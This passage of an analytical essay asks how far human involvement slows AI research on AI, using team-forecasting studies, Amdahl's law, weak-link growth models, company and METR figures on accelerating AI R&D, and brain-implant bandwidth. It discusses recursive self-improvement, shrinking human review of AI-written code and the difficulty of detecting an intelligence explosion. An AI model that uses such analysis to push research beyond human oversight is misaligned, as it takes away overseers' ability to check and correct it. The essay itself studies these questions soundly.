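| The four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| The betting market | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people who had AI scored about 13.6 on average, barely better than those without it and far worse than the models. The nine who reasoned back and forth with the AI, whom Ming calls "Cyborgs", beat all four models. They scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives, but cognitive ability did not predict who forecast well with AI.

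This is the sort of team gain that Munkittrick had in mind. But Ming sorted people into styles after watching how they worked, and with only nine people in this group, their advantage over the four models' average could be due to chance. Ming plans a larger trial that would, where feasible, assign people to styles. If the trial confirmed the advantage, a company would still want to know whether it could teach the style or would have to find the few people who already have it.

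Nearly all these experiments also fail to test combinations of models from different laboratories. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that forecasts improved when three different leading models reviewed one another's work, but not when three copies of one model did. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weak forecaster with independent errors can add more to a group than a strong one that repeats what the group already knows. That weak forecaster could be a person or another company's model. A team gain therefore does not establish that a person was necessary, even in practice, unless the person also beats the best available mixture of machines.

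### When a computer can check the answer

Programming and mathematics are closer than medicine to the work of building AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found some of the candidate studies for their 2026 collection in reviews of software-engineering research, but the collection's average also covers teaching and medicine, so it is a poor guide to programming.

These fields might differ because a computer can often check a program by running tests, and it can verify a proof written in a formal language. A person and an AI working together then don't have to judge whose answer to trust, because they can try both and keep the one that passes. Suppose the AI solves 90 problems in 100, the person solves 40, and their failures are independent. Together they would solve about 94. If the person tries only the 10 problems the AI failed to solve, the four extra solutions take little time, and apart from that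 time the partnership cannot do worse than the AI alone.

Automatic checking should make team gains more common, but it also makes the person's help easier to do without. The AI's owner can let it try each failed problem another hundred times, or pass the problem to a different model, and the check will identify any attempt that works. Once the AI solves 99 problems in 100, a person can add at most one more. People are more useful where the check is poor, since a program can pass every test and still do something nobody wanted. Someone then has to notice the failure, and the team must again decide whether to trust the person's judgment or the AI's.

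### Who chooses the problem

Defenders of human involvement can reply that these experiments leave out what people are best at. Someone chose the cases, wrote the questions and decided what would count as a good answer before the doctors and the models were tested. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge part of this limitation, noting that their analysis excludes any task that the person or the AI could not do alone, because they required a score for each. Csaszar and colleagues expect companies to keep gaining an advantage from framing problems in distinctive ways, even if AI makes good forecasts available to everyone.

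The reply is right about the experiments, but it confuses the skill of finding good problems with the authority to say what people want.

Finding good problems is a skill that experiments could measure. Researchers could have people, AI systems and pairs each propose research projects, give every project the same resources, and let judges who don't know where the ideas came from rate the results. The Kickstarter tournament partly tested this skill, because picking projects that will succeed is a large part of choosing what to work on. The machine did better, but people had thought of the projects, and the amount of money a gadget attracts may be easier to predict than the value of a research idea. Ming's notes on the nine successful forecasters suggest that people do contribute to this kind of work, because they explored what might make the forecast wrong while the model kept to the data.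 Correspondence chess players who choose openings for the engine to analyse are also framing a problem. None of this evidence is strong, and none of it suggests that choosing problems is a permanent exception to the pattern in chess, where people contributed for as long as they could see something the machine could not.

Authority over goals is different because it does not depend on the person being more accurate than the machine. If a city's residents want a quieter park more than a larger one, they are expressing a preference, which a better forecaster could not correct. An AI might predict that preference very well, but it would still be the residents' preference. The team gain is undefined here because the person sets the standard for judging the pair's performance.

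People are indispensable to deciding what an intelligence explosion would be for, but they need not be involved in every round of it. People decided long ago that the aim of chess is checkmate, and chess engines have pursued that aim without further human input about the goal. Setting a goal once takes little time and doesn't slow later rounds. But the aims of AI research are much vaguer than checkmate, and people often discover what they wanted only after seeing the result. If they must examine each new system before they can say what the next one should do, choosing goals becomes a human step in every round.

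## How far people slow or limit AI research on AI

When each round of research includes a human step, faster machines shorten only the other steps, so the human step takes up a growing share of the total time.

Suppose that a round of research takes a year when people do all the work. A share h of that work will always need people, and machines do the rest s times as fast. A round then takes h + (1 − h)/s years, so research speeds up by a factor of

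1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run when only part of it can use extra processors. It gives these speed-ups:

| Share of the original work that needs people | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 100 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
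| None | 10 | 100 | No limit |

Suppose a company's machines are already 100 times as fast as people, and its staff still do 10 per cent of the original work. Making the machines another 100 times faster would speed up research by only 9 per cent, while cutting the human share to 1 per cent would make research more than five times as fast.

The share h is measured against the original work, meaning the effort that people once put into each result. Someone who spends all day checking machines' work may supply only a hundredth of that effort per result. The Decoder describes a future that Anthropic thinks it is heading for, in which people still direct the research but a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. h could be no more than 1 per cent in the first case and 0.1 per cent in the second.

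### A minimum time for each round

The formula assumes that machines work at a fixed speed, but in an intelligence explosion they get faster with every round. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten rounds take just under 24 months, and all the rounds after that would fit into a single day. Now suppose people need two months in every round to interpret the results and decide what to build, so no round can take less than two months. The first three rounds still take 12, 6 and 3 months, but the rest take 2 months each. Ten rounds take 35 months, and the next ten take another 20.

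If each round doubles the systems' ability, both processes reach 1,024 times the original ability after ten rounds, only 11 months apart. In theory, the process with no minimum then passes every finite level within a day, while the other grows exponentially, doubling its ability every two months. A process with a fixed minimum time per round can't grow faster than exponentially unless each round multiplies ability by more than the last. But six doublings a year is still a 64-fold increase, so a two-month human step would prevent a runaway process without making progress slow.

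Companies can also overlap their rounds. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* So a company with people in the loop can already finish a new model every month or two. Overlapping works as long as the designers of one model don't need the previous one's results. If they do, a month of review delays every later model.

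### Weak links

Economists arrive at a similar limit by asking how easily machines can substitute for people. They often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, which for research might look like this:

R = [h L^ρ + (1 − h) M^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

R is research output, L is the work people do and M is the work machines do. All three start at 1, and h is now the weight on human work. The elasticity, σ, measures how readily a company can replace one kind of work with the other. When σ is above 1, plenty of machine work can make up for a shortage of people. When it is below 1, more of one kind of work adds little to output without more of the other.

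In that second case ρ is negative, so M^ρ shrinks towards zero as machine work grows, and output approaches a ceiling of h^(1/ρ) times L. If the amount of human work stays the same, the ceilings are:

| Elasticity σ | Ceiling when h is 10% | Ceiling when h is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 times today's output | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 10,000 times | 100 million times |
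| 1 or more | None | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the function has the same form as Amdahl's law. At 0.8 there is still a ceiling, but research could grow thousands of times over before people held it back much. Somebody who expects people to limit an explosion therefore needs to show that machines substitute for them badly, not just imperfectly.

The ceiling rises as h falls, and it vanishes once machines can do every task, because h is then zero and output equals M. With σ at 0.5, if engineers automated half of the remaining human work every year, the ceiling would double every year. People could then limit research to exponential growth for a long time, even though each task would eventually be automated.

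*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of research to a 2017 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who worked out when automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. Charles Jones has since argued that people will delay such an explosion for a long time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He calls such tasks weak links, and thinks growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

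In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a model of this kind to important sectors of the American economy. They found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. It accounts for about half of past economic growth, according to a summary of their talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026). But each newly automated task soon becomes cheap, and the tasks not yet automated limit output. If software makes up 2 per cent of the economy and σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer.

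The model's forecasts are modest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes one in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, objects that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by then. Coey attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

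The two sides could agree on the mathematics and still disagree about how soon h will fall. Jones and Tonetti have some support from history, since many technologies have improved enormously without transforming growth. But their result applies less well to an intelligence explosion, because a whole economy includes nursing, building and farming, while AI research consists mostly of thinking, programming and running experiments on computers. AI research therefore has fewer weak links, and machines might take them over sooner. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" ability, which improves algorithms, from "broad" ability, which raises economic output. Narrow ability could accelerate for some time while broad ability and measured growth hardly changed.

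### Limits that have nothing to do with people

A shortage of anything essential can produce the same ceiling. If L stands for computing power instead of human work, the equation describes a machine-only laboratory with unlimited AI researchers and too few chips to test their ideas. Its output still levels off if ideas substitute poorly for experiments.

Experiments use a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing on final training runs and 90 per cent on experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a product. Better researchers can get more out of the same chips by choosing experiments well or running smaller ones, but nobody knows how far this can go. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour substitutes for experimental computing, but their results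 were inconclusive. The total supply of chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, though good data could also run short.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a partial success could fade without any shortage. Training a model might involve two processes, only one of which AI improves. Even if that process came to need almost no computation, the other would need as much as before. An algorithm may also be near its natural limit. For example, software that uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. In either case progress would speed up for a while and then slow down. If a laboratory that ran without people stalled, we should conclude that it needed brains only if adding people would have got it moving again.

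### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about their own work

Nobody has measured h directly. What exists is mostly a set of figures that AI companies have published about parts of their own work.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Claude, its AI system, now writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's products and tools. Human code review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, under which the steps that have not been sped up limit the speed of the whole process.

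If the same engineers work the same hours and produce eight times as much code, they can spend at most an eighth as long on each piece, including reading it. They must be reviewing less closely, leaving some of the review to machines, or producing code that needs less checking. The volume of code alone would force reviewers to withdraw, whereas Tyler expected them to withdraw as they gained confidence.

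Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate how much more a researcher at Anthropic achieves with coding agents, given the eightfold increase in code. Every model gave more than a twofold increase. If research needs code in fixed proportion to everything else, the increase would be eightfold. If engineers write extra code only because it has become easier to write, the true gain is smaller. Kwa assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, which outsiders cannot check. He adds that others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and that Claude checked his mathematics but nobody else did.

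Anthropic has also tried to measure research as a whole. It said in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development, up from about 1 per cent in March. Vlădescu (2026), in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași*, relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the method. One Claude agent searched internal messages and documents and identified about 15,000 pieces of research and development work. A second examined how people and machines had done each piece, and a third rated the AI's contribution on a six-level scale from none to full autonomy. "Leads" means that the AI did most of the work while a person supervised. No piece of work in August was fully autonomous, although about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time, as International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026) reports.

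The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in five months is striking, but Claude was rating itself, and the figure counts tasks rather than hours. It also doesn't follow that h is 74 per cent, because AI may help people do the remaining tasks much faster than before. If Claude had done 26 per cent of the original work instantly and everything else had stayed the same, research would have sped up by a factor of only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35.

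In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours.

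How often people intervene can matter more than how long each intervention takes them. Suppose an AI agent can do a task in one hour that would take a person six, but on half its tasks it gets stuck and waits four hours for someone to answer a question. The average task then takes three hours, so the speed-up falls from six times to two, even if each answer takes only a minute to write. A company can shorten the wait by having staff available day and night, or avoid it by letting the agent guess.

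### Judging what is worth doing

Judging which research to pursue, which researchers often call taste, is the part of AI research most likely to keep needing people. According to gentic.news' account of Anthropic's figures, the company compared the next step its models chose in research sessions with the step a person had chosen. The best model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic still thinks people are better at knowing which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end. Choosing the next step within a project is also easier than choosing the project, because somebody has already decided what the project should achieve.

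Outside researchers have found larger gaps when nobody specifies what a good answer looks like. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and newer models have since appeared. But the results fit the pattern Cunningham and colleagues found in the companies' own tests, where models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem but rarely solved complex debugging problems.

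If human judgement is the last bottleneck, the delay it causes depends on how often a project needs it. A researcher who chooses a direction once a quarter hardly slows the work. But as agents produce more results, people have more to interpret, and an experienced researcher cannot read eight times as many papers in a week.

### Whether progress has accelerated

Figures on code and tasks cannot establish that AI systems are improving faster, because engineers could write far more code without building better models. The broadest evidence on whether AI systems are improving faster comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining employee surveys and data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staff numbers,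 and interviewed about 15 employees.

Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the company's models have gained on it at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If that is right, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025.

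The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. As Lorica notes, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for machines to practise on.

Including unreleased models changes the result considerably. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and otherwise no change in pace. Anthropic's own estimate had risen from at least 1.5 in one model's documentation to about 1.7 in another's before METR reported 1.9 with the newest internal models included. The acceleration may still be growing, or the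 last few points may happen to be high.

Another common measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Over eight months of progress in two* used the rise in Mythos Preview's index score to project a time horizon of 87 hours. METR's direct tests showed only that it was at least 16 hours, which Anthropic reports was near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. This independent measure was therefore no longer precise enough to confirm the acceleration for the most capable systems.

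The public also cannot see a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

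His reason is plausible, but the company's earlier statements are grounds for wanting evidence beyond its word. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

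Outsiders generally depend on what companies choose to disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure how far companies have automated AI research. It also warns that nobody may be able to detect an extreme intelligence explosion in advance or rule one out.

### What a doubling implies about the human share

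Taken at face value, METR's findings describe a hybrid system that is speeding up, in which people remain in charge and much of the acceleration comes from their use of models as research assistants. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. So people were still necessary in practice in October 2026, at least at Anthropic. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, which would have been the best evidence on how much people slow the work.

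A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in what researchers do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much larger. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Her argument goes in three steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training computing. If the two used to contribute equally, and computing still grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. (Before, one unit from each made two. Now three from algorithms and one from computing make four.) Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
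2. Better algorithms come from research labour and from computing for experiments. If both matter equally and substitute for each other with an elasticity of 1, output goes up with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore increase between four and nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

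She compares this to putting every researcher in a time warp where ten days pass for each day outside. Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer in informal polls and interviews that METR looked at. Those who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the figure for an earlier model a few months before.

If people really get ten or twelve times as much done, Amdahl's law limits the human share, h. Even with infinitely fast machines, a twelvefold speed-up requires h to be at most a twelfth, or about 8 per cent. That would be a very large change, since people did almost all of this work themselves a few years ago.

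The number isn't safe to rely on, though. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge such speed-ups accurately. Technical workers in METR's own survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Staff may also report speed-ups on tasks they would never have attempted without AI, which are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their original work.

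Cotra's calculation also doesn't independently confirm the survey, because it depends heavily on the elasticity in the second step. Suppose labour and experimental computing matter equally but have an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. With the same chips, no amount of labour could more than double the rate at which researchers improve algorithms, so a threefold acceleration would be impossible. If METR is right about both the speed and the cause, a bottleneck that tight is unlikely. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, such a bottleneck remains possible, because algorithms would have to improve only 1.8 times as fast. To achieve that, labour would have to increase about ninefold at an elasticity of 0.5, but only about threefold at an elasticity of 1.

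### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI could double the pace of research and still not start an intelligence explosion, because the extra speed might depend on hiring more people and buying more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when the acceleration would sustain itself with no growth in those inputs. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which ability reaches infinity in a finite time.)

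Their condition is the product of three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent:

(algorithms' response to research effort) × (research effort's response to AI ability) × (AI ability's response to better algorithms) > 1.

The first elasticity accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If the product of the two elasticities is above 1, each gain speeds up the next. If it is below 1, growth fades unless people, chips or data keep increasing. Human steps can lower the second elasticity, because smarter models will add little to research effort if all their work depends on decisions by the same few people.

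Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first elasticity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They put the third at 6.5, on a scale where each extra point on the Epoch index multiplies ability by about 2.7. Sustained acceleration then requires the second to exceed 1/6.5, meaning that each point gained on the index must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Based on the speed-up engineers report since coding agents appeared, the actual figure is about 9 per cent. The product of the three elasticities is therefore about 0.6, too low to sustain acceleration, though Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising.

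A loop of that strength can still have a large effect. In the simplest case, each unit of growth from outside the loop adds another 0.6 units, which add 0.36, and so on, for a total approaching 2.5. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with a loop that would fade if the supply of people and chips stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and changing one input reverses its conclusion. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is an estimate for the main stage of training. Another estimate they list, for the whole process of building a model, is tenfold a year. Using that figure in the same formula lowers the threshold from 15 per cent to about 7, below the 9 per cent that engineers' reports imply. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six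 months. If research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of effort is achieving less, and the threshold is higher.

Naam estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger even with full automation, which implies a much wider gap. He also reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing no improvement. He published his estimate in September, and METR's later assessment gives some reason to think he was too pessimistic about Anthropic. But METR measured how fast models improved, and did not establish that improvement would keep accelerating if Anthropic stopped adding people and chips.

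Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration would reach superintelligence within a year. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, had expected AI systems to be able to build their own successors by the end of 2028, but now thinks 2027 is more likely, according to Vlădescu. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is still March 2028. All three forecasts depend on h continuing to fall, even on the tasks that agents still do worst.

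An experiment could measure the human share much better than these indirect estimates. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of research labour and computing to their teams or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the labour, twice the computing, or both. A company could test human time in the same way, by giving several teams the same agents and chips, randomly varying the hours of human attention each team gets, and comparing the models they produce. If the teams with the least attention did as well as the rest, people would be adding little to the research, though someone would still have to check that the models were equally good in ways the tests did not cover.

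## What direct brain-computer links could change

A researcher who directs AI agents types instructions and reads the results on a screen. If people slow AI research mainly because typing and reading are slow, a direct link between brain and computer might let them keep up, and brains could stay useful for longer in an intelligence explosion. This assumes that the brain has much more information to send than fingers can type, or could use much more than it receives through the eyes.

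### Why some people want to merge

In *The Merge* (2017), Altman argued that the merge had already begun, because phones were directing people's actions and social media was shaping their moods. He thought it could go further in several ways, including electrodes in the brain or close friendship with a chatbot. He wrote that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and AI had better form one team. Otherwise, humans might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing left to do. Little of this depends on the speed of the connection, since someone whose best friend is a chatbot has merged in Altman's sense even if they communicate by typing.

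Elon Musk's case for Neuralink, the implant company he co-founded, depends on speed. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote him as saying that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to let people be "symbiotic with AI", and that "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, quotes a 2017 interview in which Musk said that a tight enough connection would make the AI part of you rather than "other". The AI would relate to your cortex as your cortex relates to the limbic system, a set of older brain structures involved in emotion.

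The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy has turned the idea into a programme called bci/acc, for brain-computer interface accelerationism. He explained it in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, recorded soon after Neuralink's first human implant. McConaghy expected superintelligent AI within three to ten years and thought nobody could slow it down, since a single defector could overtake everyone else. He concluded that people must get access to hardware as good as the machines'. He considered mind uploading too far off, so he proposed connecting each brain to a silicon co-processor. He argued that the connection must be fast because a slow one would hold back both the brain and the chip, and because a powerful co-processor guided only at the speed of speech might drift away from what its owner wanted. He compared a fast link to reinforcement learning from human feedback, with one person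 training one machine continuously.

McConaghy describes two ways that healthy people could come to adopt brain implants. Neuralink has started with implants, so it must solve the engineering problems, satisfy regulators and then persuade healthy people to have brain surgery. Other companies could start with headsets that need no surgery and find an application that millions of people want, such as silent messaging. Customers would then ask for better performance, and some would eventually accept implants to get it.

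### From the brain to the computer and back

Suppose a paralysed woman wants to move a cursor to a button. She tries to move her hand, and an array of perhaps 100 electrodes in her motor cortex, which controls movement, picks up the firing of nearby neurons. A program called a decoder has learned from her earlier attempts which firing patterns go with which movements. It estimates her intended direction, and the computer moves the cursor. She sees it drift too far left and corrects it, and her control improves with practice. She gets this feedback through her eyes, but some systems also provide feedback by stimulating the brain. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites an experiment in which stimulating the cortex produced sensations of touch and improved the control of a robotic arm.

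A brain-computer link loses information at every stage. The electrodes detect only a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons, and the recordings are noisy and change over time. Better hardware can reduce these losses, but Jiang identifies one that it can't remove, because much of a user's brain activity doesn't reflect what she means to say or do. A word may be active in her language system because she is about to say it, is reading it, or is trying not to say it. She may also prepare a movement and then cancel it. Before the computer can treat a decoded word as her statement, she has to choose and confirm it, which takes time however many electrodes she has.

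Sending information into the brain has a similar difficulty. Stimulation can make neurons fire, but the rest of the brain has to make use of the result. In Jiang's example, a pattern of cortical activity copied from one pianist to another would work only if it fit the second pianist's hands, muscle control and past experience. Jiang thinks stimulation could speed up practice without replacing it. He leaves open whether facts and concepts could be written into a brain, which matters more for AI research than piano playing does. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubts they could because each brain represents concepts in its own way, so there is no standard format for a transfer.

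### How fast the links are

Engineers compare links by their information rate, which Claude Shannon defined in 1948 as the amount of uncertainty that a message removes per second. Let X be what the user meant and Y what the computer received. In the notation of *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception*, the rate over t seconds is

R = [U(X) − U(X|Y)] / t,

where U(X) is the uncertainty about X beforehand and U(X|Y) is what remains afterwards. If there are N equally likely options, U(X) is log₂ N bits, so selecting the right square from a grid of 1,024 conveys 10 bits. Errors are expensive. If the computer reads a yes-or-no answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, each answer conveys only 0.53 bits.

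Cursor control through brain implants has improved a great deal. In 2017, three patients in a Stanford study reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink's first patient reached 9.51 in 2024, according to the fan site ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* Neuralink had 21 participants by January, according to company figures relayed in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Several had exceeded 8 to 10 bits a second, the range the company gives for able-bodied people using a mouse, and one passed 10 in his first week.

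These are a company's reports of its best results, but they still don't fit Musk's argument. The first patient reached 9.51 bits a second with only 15 per cent of his electrodes working. If electrodes were the main limit, patients with more working electrodes should be far ahead of him by now, but the reported results don't show this. The test itself may limit speed, since users still have to find each target with their eyes.

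In the best recent result for text, two people with paralysis typed by attempting 30 different finger movements, each of which selected a key. One typed up to 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute with 95 per cent accuracy, and the other up to 47 characters with 81 per cent, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts*. If all 30 keys are counted as equally likely, each character carries 4.9 bits, so the faster typist sent about 9 bits a second before allowing for errors. But ordinary English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit, which reduces the rate to 1.8 bits a second. Also at 1 bit a character, a 2023 interface that decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute carried about 5 bits a second. A link rated on cursor control can therefore have a bit rate several times that of a link rated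 on text, or the reverse, without being better or worse.

Writing into the brain has produced poorer results, which are also harder to express in bits. Companies spent decades developing implants that stimulate the retina's surviving cells with signals from a camera. Zheng and Meister report that all the patients remained legally blind and that the main companies went out of business.

Paradromics, another implant maker, claims its device transmits more than 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. It says this rate is 10 to 20 times that in Neuralink's trials. The figure comes from the company's own hardware benchmark, not from patients using the device to communicate. It may fairly measure the device's capacity, but it doesn't measure how much information a person could produce to send.

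### Bostrom's objection

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that implants were unlikely to produce superhuman intelligence. Surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention and verbal memory. A severely disabled person might reasonably accept those risks, but a healthy person would want a large benefit, and can already get most of the benefits of a computer without an implant.

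Bostrom's argument would still apply if the surgery were perfectly safe. The retina can send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to extracting meaning from them. Zheng and Meister put the optic nerve's capacity at up to 100 million bits a second, which would strengthen his argument. The brain has nothing comparable to interpret data from a new channel of the same capacity. To think faster, a person would need to upgrade all the neural machinery that makes sense of information, which is almost the whole brain. Bostrom calls such a device a "whole brain prosthesis" and points out that it would be a general AI. He adds that "a computer might as well have a metal casing as one of bone", so anyone who could build the device could skip the surgery.

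The argument covers the intermediate cases only briefly. A device might upgrade just one faculty, and working memory is a natural candidate because it holds only a few items at a time. Machines might also, for a time, be able to replace some brain functions but not others, and a hybrid would then outperform either a brain or a machine alone. These are good reasons to expect hybrids, but most hybrids could use a screen instead of an implant. An implant would be worth having only for a faculty that must exchange information with the rest of the brain too quickly, or in too much detail, for the senses to manage. Extra working memory might qualify, but it would have to read and write concepts instead of hand movements, and concepts have no standard format.

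Mijail Serruya, a neurologist, reached a similar conclusion in 2026 by comparing species. In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, written under the name mdserruya, he notes that bonobos and humans have much the same eyes, ears, hands and vocal tracts, so information enters and leaves their brains at about the same rate. He attributes the difference in what they can do to the internal structure of their brains, and argues that even a perfect Neuralink would not give a bonobo human abilities.

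The bonobo comparison shows that a wide channel is not enough to create intelligence. A wider channel could still be useful to a person, who already has the necessary internal structure. The comparison also shows how easily one could misread a success. If the bonobo were connected to a powerful AI, the pair might do excellent research, but nobody would credit the bonobo. Serruya proposes augmenting the brain with a second neural structure that develops alongside it. If that worked, it would increase what the person could think, which adding channels alone does not do.

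### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, who are biologists at the California Institute of Technology, tried to measure how much information people handle when they act. They asked how many different things a person could have done in a given time and ignored variations that made no difference, such as how hard a typist hit a key. Some of their estimates are:

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
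|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 120 words a minute, 5 characters a word, 1 bit a character | 10 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | One of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | One of about 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Measured reading speeds | 28–45 |
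| Recognising objects | Trials lasting half a second | 30–50 |

Professional players of the video game *StarCraft* also process information at about 10 bits per second. Their fingers move faster than a typist's, but they choose among fewer keys, as Zimmer (2024) explained in The New York Times.

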